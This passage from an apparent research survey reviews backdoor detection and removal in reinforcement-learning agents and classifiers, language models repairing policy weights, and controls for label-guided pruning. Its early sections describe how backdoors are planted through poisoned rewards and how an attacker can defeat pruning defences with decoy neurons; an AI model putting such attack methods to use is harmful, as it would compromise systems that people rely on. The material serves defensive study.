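This share should be close to a half for a neuron that responds to both in the same way. For many neurons it differed significantly from a half, and for some it differed by a lot.

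Significance alone is weak evidence here. With this many observations, a share of 51.4% would pass the usual 5% threshold if the observations were independent, and about 13 of the 256 neurons would pass by chance if none distinguished the trigger from the goal. An agent without a backdoor would presumably also respond differently to the two things being compared, a cross of lava and a goal square, so a neuron that differs isn't necessarily part of the backdoor.

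Vyas and colleagues built a detector that doesn't depend on this comparison. It learns each neuron's normal range from 10,000 episodes without the trigger, then raises an alarm when the number of neurons outside their range exceeds a threshold. The best version set the range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of episodes without it, for an F1 score (which combines missed triggers and false alarms) of 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

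That version was the best found across nine ranges and 80 thresholds. A defender could use clean episodes to set the false-alarm rate, but would need to know the trigger to tell which setting would catch it most often. Also, if only one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, a detector with these error rates would raise about 30 false alarms for every real one.

This method detects the trigger but does not remove the backdoor, so something else, such as a human driver, has to take over after an alarm. The researchers did not ablate the neurons that reacted to the trigger, so it is unknown whether doing so would have stopped the agent from walking into the lava.

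### Pruning backdoors out of classifiers

*Fine-Pruning* describes an early method for removing backdoors from image classifiers by pruning neurons according to their activity. The method assumes that a backdoor occupies spare neurons. The defender prunes only the last convolutional layer and stops when accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by more than four percentage points. The paper tested networks that recognise faces, traffic signs and spoken digits. In the spoken-digit network, pruning cut the trigger's success rate from 77% to 13%. The backdoors stopped working only after the defender had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, so the edit was very imprecise.

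The full defence adds fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

| Network | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-tuning alone often fails to remove a hidden trigger because neurons that are inactive on clean data receive no gradient, so their weights don't change. Pruning removes those neurons. In the face recogniser, though, fine-tuning alone was enough.

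An attacker who expects pruning can get around it. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its silent neurons, trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain, and then puts the silent ones back as decoys, which the defender deletes first. In the spoken-digit network, pruning until the trigger's success fell to 13% reduced accuracy on clean inputs by 55%, compared with 4% without the decoys. Pruning followed by fine-tuning still reduced the trigger's success to 0% in that network, because clean data now activated the neurons that carried the backdoor and fine-tuning could change them.

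A backdoor can share neurons with normal behaviour even if the attacker didn't plan it. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise attacks in internet traffic. Their backdoor made the networks classify an attack as harmless if a counter in its first packet differed by one from the same counter in the other packets. Pruning the least active neurons didn't remove the backdoor, whether they pruned the first layer, the last layer or all layers. Pruning too many neurons also reduced accuracy on normal traffic.

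Bachl and colleagues then measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with the presence of the trigger. If some neurons had served only the backdoor, their correlations should have been close to 1 and those of the other neurons close to 0. Many were in between, and they concluded that most neurons handled both the backdoor and regular traffic. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) gives the same explanation for why pruning failed to remove backdoors from spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses.

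The intrusion-detection result may be more relevant to an agent like the lander than the image results are, because the intrusion-detection networks, like the lander's, have fully connected layers and take a short list of measurements as input. Interpretation did help Bachl and colleagues, but they examined how predictions depended on inputs, which doesn't require labelling neurons. When they varied one measurement at a time and plotted the network's average prediction, the plot had a deep notch at the values the backdoor used.

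### Removing a backdoor from an agent

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to removing a backdoor from an agent by editing particular neurons. An attacker plants a backdoor by giving the agent a high reward for bad actions when a trigger appears, so the agent's value network learns to expect a high return from them. To reconstruct the trigger, the method therefore searches for a small change to the observation that raises the estimated value. It then adds this change to a clean environment and checks the real reward. If the reward falls sharply, the agent probably has a backdoor.

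To remove the hidden trigger, the method shows the agent the reconstructed trigger, finds the 10 to 30 most active neurons and sets their weights to zero. It then retrains the whole network with the reconstructed trigger present and the correct reward, while penalising large changes from the agent's original behaviour.

One test used a team of agents fighting in the strategy game StarCraft. The backdoored team won 93.0% of games without the trigger and 1.3% with it. After the treatment, it won 89.2% without the trigger and 90.7% with it. Ordinary fine-tuning in a clean environment raised the win rate with the trigger to only 5.3%.

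Chen and colleagues also retrained agents without resetting any neurons. The StarCraft team then won only 6.7% of games when the trigger was present. In a contest between two simulated humans, where certain moves by the opponent act as the trigger, the backdoored agent won 46.7% of games after reset and retraining, and 29.5% after retraining alone. The reset therefore mattered, probably because the reconstructed trigger never matches the real one exactly, and an agent can unlearn the reconstruction without unlearning the real trigger.

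It is less clear that the choice of neurons mattered. The main experiments do not include resetting 10 to 30 random neurons, or the neurons that are most active on clean observations. The method picks neurons that are highly active when the trigger is present, but some of them may be highly active all the time. Ranking neurons by how much the trigger changes their activation would be more specific. The published comparisons also measure performance after retraining, so they do not show whether the reset alone would disable the backdoor.

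*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that an explanation can help, although it explains observations, not neurons. The method identifies the moments that mattered most in games the agent lost, then finds the smallest part of the observation that is enough to reproduce the agent's actions at those moments. It treats that part as the trigger and retrains the agent to ignore it.

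In Space Invaders, the backdoored agent scored 108 when the trigger kept appearing. Plain retraining in the same environment raised this to 639, and *SHINE* raised it to 833. Yuan and colleagues also applied *SHINE*'s retraining procedure to triggers identified by two older methods. The agent scored 294 with the less accurate method and 403 with the other, both worse than plain retraining, which used no identified trigger. Since *SHINE* and the older methods were tested with the same retraining procedure, *SHINE*'s higher score must come from identifying the trigger more accurately.

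Two defences from 2026 leave the network's weights alone. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, apply much the same idea as Vyas and colleagues' detector to the agent's outputs. They record the average probability $\mu_k$ of each action $k$ in clean runs and its standard deviation $\sigma_k$, then measure how far the current probabilities $p_k$ have drifted:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

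If the drift stays high for several steps, the defence can replace the agent's action with the most typical action at that time step in clean runs. This could work badly in tasks such as Lunar Lander, where the right action at step 50 depends on where the lander started.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) defends a backdoored agent without access to its network. The method searches a simulator for sequences of opponent moves that make the agent fail. When the opponent begins such a sequence in a real game, the method plans a few steps ahead and overrides the agent's action. In a contest between simulated humans, this raised the backdoored agent's win rate from 35% to 53%. The backdoor remains in the network, so the agent is protected only while the planner is running and only against sequences that the search has found.

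## Can a fault be located in an agent's weights and repaired there?

Finding the weights that cause an agent's bad behaviour and changing only those would be a more lasting remedy than overriding its actions. Software engineers have tried this on image classifiers and on networks that steer aircraft, and since November 2026 several researchers have asked large language models to do it for policy networks. Many of the repairs work, but it is often unclear whether locating the fault contributed to their success.

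### Scoring neurons for blame

*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a repair method called BIRDNN. They tested it on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation around the aircraft and selects one of five manoeuvres. Of the system's 45 networks, 35 break at least one of its safety rules. The ACAS Xu networks were not trained by reinforcement learning, but like the lander's network, they turn a short list of measurements into an action.

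The method samples inputs from a region where the network breaks a rule. Let $N$ be the sampled inputs on which it misbehaves, and $P$ an equal number on which it behaves properly, taken from just outside the region if necessary. Neuron $j$'s responsibility for the fault is

$$r_j = \left|\sum_{x \in N} h_j(x) - \sum_{x \in P} h_j(x)\right|.$$

Like a concept label, this score does not depend on a neuron's outgoing weights. A neuron may score highly because it correctly detects a dangerous situation, even though the fault lies in a later neuron's response. Summing activations can also hide a difference between good and bad inputs. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half of the bad inputs, 2 on the other half and 1 on every good input, its responsibility is zero.

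BIRDNN takes the ten neurons with the highest scores and adjusts only their weights, using a search method called particle swarm optimisation. The search keeps 20 candidate settings of those weights. Each candidate $x$ moves with a velocity $v$, and random pulls draw it towards the best setting it has found so far, $p$, and the best that any candidate has found, $g$:

$$v \leftarrow 0.8\,v + a\,(p - x) + b\,(g - x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

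Here $a$ and $b$ are new random numbers between 0 and 0.41 at each step. The best setting is the one with the lowest value of

$$0.6 \times (\text{share of bad inputs still wrong}) + 0.4 \times (\text{performance lost on good inputs}).$$

BIRDNN's repair corrected all of the bad test inputs on three ACAS Xu networks and lost no performance on the good ones. Because the test used 10,000 bad inputs, the true share of bad inputs that remain wrong is probably below 0.03%. Another method, CARE, chooses neurons by estimating their causal effect and then runs the same kind of search. It corrected between 99.35% and 100% of the bad inputs, also without losing performance on the good ones, but took 198 to 370 seconds, compared with about 17 for BIRDNN.

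Liang and colleagues conclude that their score finds a more appropriate set of neurons, but their comparison doesn't include ten neurons chosen at random. Two quite different ways of assigning blame both led to nearly perfect repairs, so many other sets of ten might have worked too.

An engineer using this method on an agent would have to judge each candidate by its return over whole runs, because a better action in one state can lead to worse states later. The search can try up to 2,000 candidates, which is practical for Lunar Lander but not for a slow simulator.

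### What neuron-level repair costs

Repairing classifiers is harder. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods, including CARE but not BIRDNN, under the same conditions on five image classifiers.

| What the method adjusts | Methods tested | Average relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 6 | +0.17% |
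| Particular layers | 2 | −0.50% |
| Particular neurons | 8 | −1.01% |

The neuron-level methods corrected more errors than the layer-level methods did, but they also broke predictions that had been right, which can easily lower overall accuracy. If a classifier is right on 86% of images, correcting a tenth of its errors gains 1.4 percentage points, but breaking one in fifty of its correct answers loses 1.7.

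One of the eight methods, INNER, interprets the network by probing its hidden layers to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the errors. It then adjusts the faulty neurons so that their features resemble normal ones. In the study's statistical ranking, INNER was in the second-best group for correcting errors, but in the lowest groups for overall accuracy and for preserving correct predictions. Interpreting the neurons evidently didn't keep the edit from breaking predictions that had been correct.

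These results all come from classifiers whose errors are scattered over many kinds of image. The ACAS Xu faults are much easier to target because they lie in known regions of a five-number input. The study also found that repair works better on small models. A small agent that fails in one recognisable situation may therefore be easier to repair than these classifiers.

### A language model edits the weights

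In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to find and repair a fault. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model receives a network's weights, reasons about what the network computes, and changes some of the weights without training the network further. For small networks, the model can read the weights as plain text, with one line for each input unit listing its weights to the next layer.

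One repair involved a policy network trained with PPO to drive a simulated car. The car had to back up before jumping over a strip, but it drove into the ramp and stalled, and it failed in all 256 episodes tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed about 6,000 of the network's 171,664 weights (3.5%) in a single reply. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) accepts this measurement as solid but notes that it covers one task and one edit. Astra also had more than the weights, since the prompt included the policy's score and a recording of one failed episode. Anyone watching that recording could see the car stall without inspecting the weights.

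Takehi and colleagues report other successes in the same post, including a language model that became much better at mathematics after an edit. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that these experiments use different techniques. Astra repaired the car's network by reading raw numbers, without tools. For the language model, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights and could run the model on practice problems. The language-model result is no evidence that Astra can understand a network by reading its weights as text.

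### Repair by replacement

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiments with a different language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and new networks, including two agents deliberately trained to fail. In MountainCar, the engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Kundu rewarded the agent for any progress to the right, and it learned to push right constantly and never reached the flag. A Lunar Lander agent, trained with a reward that did not penalize hovering but penalized coming to rest as much as crashing, hovered until time ran out.

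Claude received the environment's source code, the weights and one recorded failure, but no information about the altered rewards. It had five attempts at each network and could not test any of its edits. The table shows success rates over 1,024 episodes.

| | MountainCar | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0% | 0% |
| Best edit | 100% | 85.6% |
| Median edit | 99.9% | 84.9% |
| Weights changed (best edit) | 1.5% | 19.2% |
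| Weights changed (median) | 5.8% | 19.2% |
| Hand-written controller | 100% | 80.3% |

The last row helps explain the others, because every edited network implements a known textbook controller. For MountainCar, that controller pushes in whatever direction the car is already moving. Claude made one hidden unit detect the car's direction by having it compute $\tanh(1000v)$, where $v$ is the velocity. The output of $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, and even a speed of 0.01 gives practically 1 or −1. Claude then connected this unit to the actions strongly enough to override everything the network had learned. Four of the five edits also set the output weights of the other 63 units in the last hidden layer to zero.

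In the lander edits, Claude went further by recalling the hand-written controller that comes with the environment, rebuilding it out of hidden units, and disconnecting the trained units. Kundu calls these edits "grafted controllers, not repairs".

Claude's diagnoses of the faults were correct as far as they went. It said that the lander held its vertical speed at zero and barely responded to its height. Kundu checked this and found that the network's preference for the main engine changed by 27.7 for each unit of vertical speed but by only 2.0 for each unit of height. But the edits made little use of the diagnosis, since the same controller would have replaced the lander's network whatever its fault.

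*Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026) notes that earlier work never examined whether the same results were possible without a language model. Kundu's study makes a related and equally useful comparison between repairing a network and ignoring it. In a separate experiment, Claude wrote networks for the same tasks starting from all-zero weights, again without testing them.

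| Average return | Best repaired network | Networks written from zero |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −119.6 | −134.4 to −103.7 |
| LunarLander | 249.5 | 249.9 to 260.6 |

The figures for each new network come from 100 episodes, so small differences mean little. But on Lunar Lander, all five networks written from scratch did at least as well as the best repair. The trained weights seem to have contributed nothing beyond what the textbook controller already provided.

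This approach fails when the language model can't write a good controller. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the best network that Claude wrote from zero without testing scored −172.8, while a PPO agent reached −90.8 after only 100,000 steps of training. People usually train agents for tasks where nobody can write down a good controller, and in those tasks a repair would have to preserve what the agent has learned.

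The original car edit comes closer to that. According to Kundu, Astra built an extra pathway from a few units in each layer. Once the car is past the ramp, this pathway becomes inactive and the trained network controls the car again. The repair is local in the useful sense that the agent kept its skills. But Astra added a missing manoeuvre and a condition for using it, which required knowing how to override the old units but not which of them had made the car stall.

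Other tests suggest that language models often guess what a policy network is for. Kundu padded four control policies to eight inputs and four actions, which is Lunar Lander's format, and asked Claude to name the task each had learned. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, although only seven attempts involved the Lunar Lander policy. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly describes one model's reading as "local arithmetic plus priors", and warns that an edit which improves a score may come from search rather than understanding.

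Even a successful edit based on a diagnosis may not identify a unique fault. The language model in Takehi and colleagues' post tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the activations, written by two of the model's layers. Subtracting that direction raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In Kundu's replication, Claude left those layers alone and changed the output instead, partly by making the choice of each next word more random. The score rose from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. If a change in either place removes the symptom, the success of one edit can't show that the fault was in the place edited.

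### Diagnosis and repair scored separately

Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, planted known faults so that diagnosis and repair could each be scored exactly. The networks play a repeated game in which both players choose between two actions each round. Each network has 32 hidden units, 1,218 weights and a memory of earlier rounds. Crayton computed the best possible policy against a known mix of opponents, rather than training one by trial and error, and could therefore check whether a repaired network was exactly optimal.

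Each fault moved one hidden unit's contribution from one action to the other, changing two output weights. A mid-sized open model from the DeepSeek family received the faulty weights and a description of the opponents. It had to give the shortest sequence of opponent moves after which the network plays wrongly, and propose a patch.

| 18 replies | Repaired | Not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed correctly | 2 | 3 |
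| Not diagnosed correctly | 2 | 11 |

The paper states that no reply repaired a network it had misdiagnosed, but its counts imply that two replies made a repair without a correct diagnosis. Diagnosis may still help, since two of the five replies with a correct diagnosis repaired the network, compared with two of the other thirteen. With so few replies, though, two or more would both diagnose the fault correctly and repair it about 30% of the time even if diagnosis and repair were unrelated.

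None of the four successful patches reversed the planted fault. Each changed a single weight and produced a different policy that was also optimal. The prompt had described the network as "changed in one output", which may have encouraged one-weight patches. When Crayton reworded the prompt, the typical patch changed two weights. Only two of the 18 replies then repaired the network, one of them by undoing the fault.

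In 62 of 66 replies about intact networks, the same model recovered every rule the network followed. Being able to say what a network does is evidently not enough to find the two numbers that make it go wrong, or to choose better ones. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of editing, similarly concludes that language models can write working control policies from scratch but lack the precision to patch faults.

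A blind evolutionary search that could change every weight did no better, repairing one of six networks after 10,000 exact evaluations. But a more structured search would probably have been easy. An engineer who knew that one unit was pushing the agent toward the wrong action could swap the two output weights of each of the 32 units in turn and measure the result, which takes 32 tests and no interpretation.

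Crayton's test is harder than the car repair, so its low success rate doesn't contradict the earlier result. The model was smaller and was given no recording of the failure, and the fault was subtle, whereas the car had failed completely. Exact scoring is possible for some agents too. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses language models to write and repair policies, guided by a model checker, the kind of tool Gross used on the sepsis policy.

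### Teaching a robot new words

The best-controlled repair of a policy so far concerns a robot that misunderstood its instructions. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, studied $\pi_{0.5}$, a 3.62-billion-parameter network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. It learned from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, and all the tests were in simulation. The policy could turn on a stove when asked in familiar words, but when asked to "activate the cooking appliances heat source", it picked up a plate.

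The network turns each piece of text, called a token, into a row of 2,048 numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else with it. Astra could examine the weights and use a limited number of simulator runs. It found words that led to the wrong behaviour and moved their embeddings towards those of words the robot already handled well. If $E_i$ is the embedding of such a word and $\bar E_{T_i}$ is the embedding of its target, or the average of several targets, the new value is

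$$E'_i = (1 - \alpha_i)E_i + \alpha_i \bar E_{T_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is between 0.5 and 1. The best of three independent sessions changed 65 of the 257,152 rows. On 765 reworded instructions that Astra had not seen, the success rate rose from 86.3% to 92.0%, with 48 failures corrected and four successes lost. The other two sessions changed 18 and 20 rows and reached 89.4% and 88.0%.

The outcome didn't change for any of the 430 instructions without an edited token. This is an advantage of editing embeddings, but it isn't evidence that the diagnosis was good. The network reads the changed rows only when an instruction contains an edited token, so even a random edit to those rows would not have affected these instructions.

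Zhang and colleagues tested random edits, along with a cruder version of Astra's, on the same 65 rows.

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 86.3% |
| Same distance, random direction | 85.2% |
| Complete replacement with the target embedding | 90.5% |
| Astra's edit | 92.0% |

The random edit failed, so the direction mattered. Complete replacement achieved about three quarters of the gain, and the remaining difference could be chance (p = 0.06). Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which words should stand for which objects and actions. Astra worked out that list itself, and the replacement control used the same list. A person could perhaps have written a similar one, or a program could have reworded the instructions before the robot received them, but the study tested neither.

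Embeddings are also unusually easy to interpret, because each row corresponds to a known piece of text. Most hidden neurons don't correspond to anything known in advance. For example, researchers needed many experiments to find out what the cheese channels in the maze agent tracked.

Astra had much less success with other faults. In 13 further sessions on this policy and another robot model, it kept only one edit, which brought no significant gain. Some of these sessions dealt with a failure much like goal misgeneralisation. When the researchers changed the task in a familiar scene, $\pi_{0.5}$ often carried out the original task, and it succeeded in only 26.3% of such tests. Three sessions produced no edit that reliably corrected this.

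Another group of sessions shows how a plausible diagnosis can fail. Robots that failed a task often opened and closed the gripper repeatedly, which looked like the cause. But failed runs had more of these movements only because they lasted longer, and the number per step was no higher than in successful runs. In one session, editing a route in the network that affected the gripper made the robot reopen it more often after grasping nothing, but successes in 352 practice episodes went from 213 to 208. BIRDNN's responsibility score could lead to the same mistake, because a neuron that tracks a consequence of the failure also behaves differently when the agent fails.

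Coelho and Solowjow (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, are more hopeful about physical failures in the same kind of policy. They suggest that a robot often gets stuck in the same recognisable way, such as hovering above an object, and that a small edit could use the matching activations to trigger a correction. The edit must also produce a movement that frees the robot, which may well be harder than detecting that it is stuck. The gripper sessions yielded a way to influence the movement, but not one that helped.

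## What comparison would show that the interpretation did the work?

Astra's edit to the robot's word embeddings was convincing partly because Zhang and colleagues also moved the same 65 rows in random directions, which didn't help. Label-guided pruning needs a similar comparison. If an engineer uses an agent's neuron labels to choose 16 neurons to remove and the agent still lands safely, this shows that the labels helped only if the agent does worse when the engineer instead removes other sets of 16 neurons that are similar in every respect except their labels.

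Pruning research has often lacked such comparisons. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, reviewed 81 papers. More than a quarter didn't compare their method with any earlier one, and another quarter compared it with only one. The researchers also pruned over 800 networks and found several ways one criterion can look better than another when it isn't.

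### What else could explain a good result

Activity is the most obvious alternative explanation. With Jiang and colleagues' 5% filter, removing every unlabelled neuron amounts to pruning by activity. The labels are also related to activity, because a neuron that fits a broad label such as "not high up" must be active often. The control compares the label-guided set with random sets that have the same mix of activity. If the label-guided set contains five rarely active neurons, seven moderately active ones and four that are nearly always on, every random set should too.

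The sets also need to match on weight size, but they can't match on everything. Three bands of activity and three of weight size already divide 64 neurons into nine groups of about seven. Much finer groups would leave few alternative sets to draw.

The layer matters too, partly because it determines how many weights are removed with each neuron. In a network with 8 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and 4 outputs, a neuron has 72 connections in the first hidden layer, 128 in the second and 68 in the third. Removing 16 neurons from the second layer therefore deletes 2,048 weights, while removing 16 from the third deletes only 1,088. The random sets should include the same number of neurons from each layer as the label-guided set.

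Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, used this control on image classifiers. They kept the same share of weights in each layer as a saliency-based method did, but chose the weights at random before training. In small networks, random pruning could hardly match the unpruned network's accuracy even when it removed only 10% or 20% of the weights. In larger ones, it matched that accuracy with 60% to 70% removed, and the differences between ways of dividing the pruning among layers also shrank. Li et al. (2022), in *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, compared the usual importance scores for pruning whole channels against random pruning and found no clear winner among the scores.

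Another control is to shuffle the labels. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on three methods that use training images to decide which weights to keep. They gave the methods images with scrambled pixels and random categories, then trained the pruned networks on the real images. The networks did just as well as when the methods had used real images. Choosing different weights at random within each layer didn't hurt performance either, so whatever the methods contributed didn't come from information in the images.

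The engineer would give each neuron's label to a different neuron in the agent and ask the same reader to choose again which neurons to prune. If the new choice works as well, the content of the labels made no difference. The engineer should swap labels only between neurons with similar activity. Otherwise, the original labels could lead to a better choice just because they contain information about activity.

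Another useful check is to remove the neurons that the reader most wanted to keep, which should do much more harm. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) applied both kinds of check to its own pruning method for image classifiers. Shuffling which weights survived in each layer, or keeping the lowest-scoring ones, made the networks less accurate, especially at high sparsity, so the choice of individual weights mattered.

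### Retraining and the choice of sparsity

Retraining can hide a bad choice of neurons or create a false difference between two choices. Blalock and colleagues collected published results for one image classifier and found that they varied nearly as much with the training and fine-tuning settings as with the pruning method. The 2023 paper *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* found that even the claim that pruning has no value mostly holds at one fine-tuning learning rate but fails at a larger one.

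More recent work on language models has similar results. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, pruned models with up to 72 billion parameters, then adjusted the remaining weights one part at a time so that each part reproduced its original activations. After this step, sophisticated pruning criteria had less of an advantage over simple ones in larger models than in smaller ones. In *Small LLMs* (2026), a model that was almost useless immediately after pruning became about as good as models pruned by other methods after it was retrained on 50 billion tokens.

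As with the Atari agents pruned by LRP, an engineer should test every pruned agent before and after retraining, and give each the same amount of retraining with the same settings.

The engineer should also fix the sparsity in advance, because Pedley and colleagues chose it after seeing the results, which probably exaggerated their gains. When a setting has to be tuned, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends choosing the value on one set of training runs and testing it on a new set.

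Even if the main test uses one fixed sparsity, results can be reported at others. Blalock and colleagues recommend at least five. On one of their classifiers, pruning by gradient looked best while more than a tenth of the weights remained, but pruning by weight size did better when fewer were left. They also trained the same classifier twice with different learning rates. Two pruning criteria did equally well on one version, but one of them was clearly better at high sparsity on the other. The label-guided set and the sets it is compared with should therefore come from the same trained agent.

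*C-SWAP* (2025) gradually prunes image classifiers using a causal measure of each neuron's importance, and it includes several of these controls. It compares this method with random pruning and a standard criterion over five random seeds. It also tests the causal ranking without the gradual procedure, which separates their effects.

### Measuring the harm directly

Direct measurement is the hardest baseline for labels to beat. An engineer can ablate the 64 neurons in a layer one at a time, run the agent for 100 episodes after each ablation, and remove the neurons whose ablation affects performance least. This requires no interpretation and takes 6,400 episodes, or about 1.9 million simulated steps if a landing lasts about 300 steps.

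Redundant neurons can spoil this ranking, but the engineer could remove only the least useful neuron, test the other 63 again, and continue until 16 are gone. If removing one neuron makes another essential, the next round of tests should show it. The number of tests is

$$64 + 63 + \dots + 49 = 904,$$

or 90,400 episodes. There are about $4.9 \times 10^{14}$ ways to choose 16 neurons from 64, so this search could still miss a better set, but it would be a strong competitor for someone working from labels.

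Labels must offer something that these measurements don't. They may require fewer steps. Jiang and colleagues used 100,000 recorded steps to choose the conditions and another 10,000 states to match them to neurons, about a seventeenth of the 1.9 million steps for single ablations. The saving hardly matters for a simulated lander, but it could matter a great deal for a real robot that might fall over during each test. Gradient saliency also needs only recorded states, so labels would have to beat it as well, at least on tasks where saliency doesn't fail as it did on Pedley and colleagues' harder ones.

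Labels might also scale better than ablation tests. The same recorded states can be used to label every neuron, while the number of ablation tests grows with the number of neurons. One round of ablation tests on a layer of 4,000 neurons would take 400,000 episodes. Finding 4,000 formulas would take longer than finding 64, but wouldn't require running the agent again.

### Neurons that matter only in an emergency

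Labels are likely to help most with a neuron that matters only in situations too rare for its effect to show up in tests. Suppose that once in 500 landings the lander tips over steeply near the ground, and one neuron triggers the engine burst that rights it. Without this neuron, the return from such a landing falls from 250 to −100. The average return falls by only 350/500, or 0.7 points, which would be hard to detect given the ordinary variation between landings.

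A test of 100 episodes would contain no such emergency about 82% of the time, since $(1 - 1/500)^{100} \approx 0.82$. The neuron would therefore probably appear safe to remove under both direct ablation and an activity heuristic.

A label such as "tilted steeply, close to the ground and falling fast" could prevent this mistake. An engineer reading it would recognise the danger without having seen a crash, and could then start 20 landings in that state with the neuron and 20 without it. If the neuron does what the label suggests, the difference should be obvious. The engineer would know from the label which state to test, whereas random testing is a very inefficient way to find it.

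Jiang and colleagues' 5% filter excludes these neurons. Lowering the threshold wouldn't be enough, because a label can describe only the kinds of state in the sample. At 300 steps per landing, 10,000 consecutive states cover about 33 landings, which have about a 6% chance of including an emergency that happens once in 500 landings. The engineer would need to create emergencies on purpose, for example by pushing the lander off course, and record those landings too.

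A high Jaccard similarity would be stronger evidence for a label if the neuron is rarely active, because wrong labels seldom score highly for such neurons. The neuron would still need to be active in more than a handful of the recorded states, since a long formula could fit five active states by accident.

An engineer could use a simpler method without labels, which is to find the recorded states in which a neuron was most active, restart the simulator from those states, and test the agent with and without the neuron. A label adds something only if a reader can use it to correctly identify dangerous states that nobody recorded, such as a steep tilt at a height where every recorded lander was upright. An experimenter can test this by constructing those states after the reader has made a prediction.

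### A full test on Lunar Lander

A test could use an agent with one hidden layer of 64 neurons and remove 16 of them. A pilot on a separate agent should first confirm that removing 16 random neurons usually does harm, so that pruning guided by good labels has a chance to do better than random pruning.

1. Train 20 agents from different random seeds. Decide beforehand what return an agent must reach to be included.
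2. Record both ordinary and disturbed landings. Find the labels on some of them and score the labels on the others.
3. Give the labels to a reader who has seen no weights, activity figures or ablation results. For each neuron, the reader writes down how much harm its removal would do and in which situations, then chooses 16 neurons to remove.
4. Remove those 16 from a copy of the agent, and the same number from other copies using the rival methods below.
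5. Run every copy from the same 100 starting positions under each of three conditions: normal landings, landings with falsified sensor readings, and landings in a crosswind that was absent from training.
6. Retrain all the copies equally and repeat the tests.

The written predictions should be specific enough that an experiment could prove them wrong. For example, Jiang and colleagues' neuron 9 has a label that roughly means "left of the pad or standing on the left leg, and not high up", with a Jaccard similarity of 0.840. A reader might predict that removing the neuron would spoil approaches from the left but not from the right. Confirming that prediction would be much better evidence than correctly guessing that the average return would fall. The experimenter can also ablate each of the 64 neurons separately and check whether the reader's ranking of harm is closer to the measured ranking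 than the saliency ranking is.

Each rival set answers a different objection.

| How the rival set of 16 is chosen | What it would mean if the rival did as well |
|---|---|
| At random, with matching activity and weight size (200 sets) | The labels added nothing beyond those properties |
| By the same reader, using shuffled labels | The content of the labels didn't matter |
| By smallest weights, lowest activity or lowest saliency | An ordinary heuristic would have been enough |
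| By repeated ablation | The labels are useful only if they save time or reveal untested dangers |

The 200 random sets allow a simple rank test. Let $m$ be the number of random sets and $b$ the number that score at least as well as the label-guided set. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this good if the labels contain no useful information, is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

If 6 of the 200 random sets do at least as well as the reader's set, $p = 7/201$, or about 0.035. If the labels were useless, the reader's set would amount to one more random draw, equally likely to rank anywhere among the 201 sets, so its chance of ranking in the top seven would be 7/201.

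*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using 6/200 instead makes false positives too common. The mistake is clearest when no random set does as well, because the simple fraction then gives a p-value of zero, which implies that chance couldn't explain the result. The correct value in that case is 1/201.

Testing under three conditions also makes it more likely that at least one result will pass by chance. To guard against this, an experimenter could name one condition as the main test in advance or require a p-value below 0.05/3 in each. Under the stricter threshold, a p-value of 0.035 would no longer pass, and at most two of 200 random sets could match the label-guided set.

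For a claim about robustness, the main comparison should be of returns under falsified readings. The label-guided agent should beat both the agents pruned using matched random sets and the unpruned agent. If it beats only the randomly pruned agents, the labels have only reduced the damage done by pruning. Training an adversary against each of 201 pruned networks would take a lot of compute, so the experimenter could run a quick attack on all of them and train adversaries against only the label-guided network and 19 random ones. The smallest possible p-value for the test with trained adversaries would then be 1/20.

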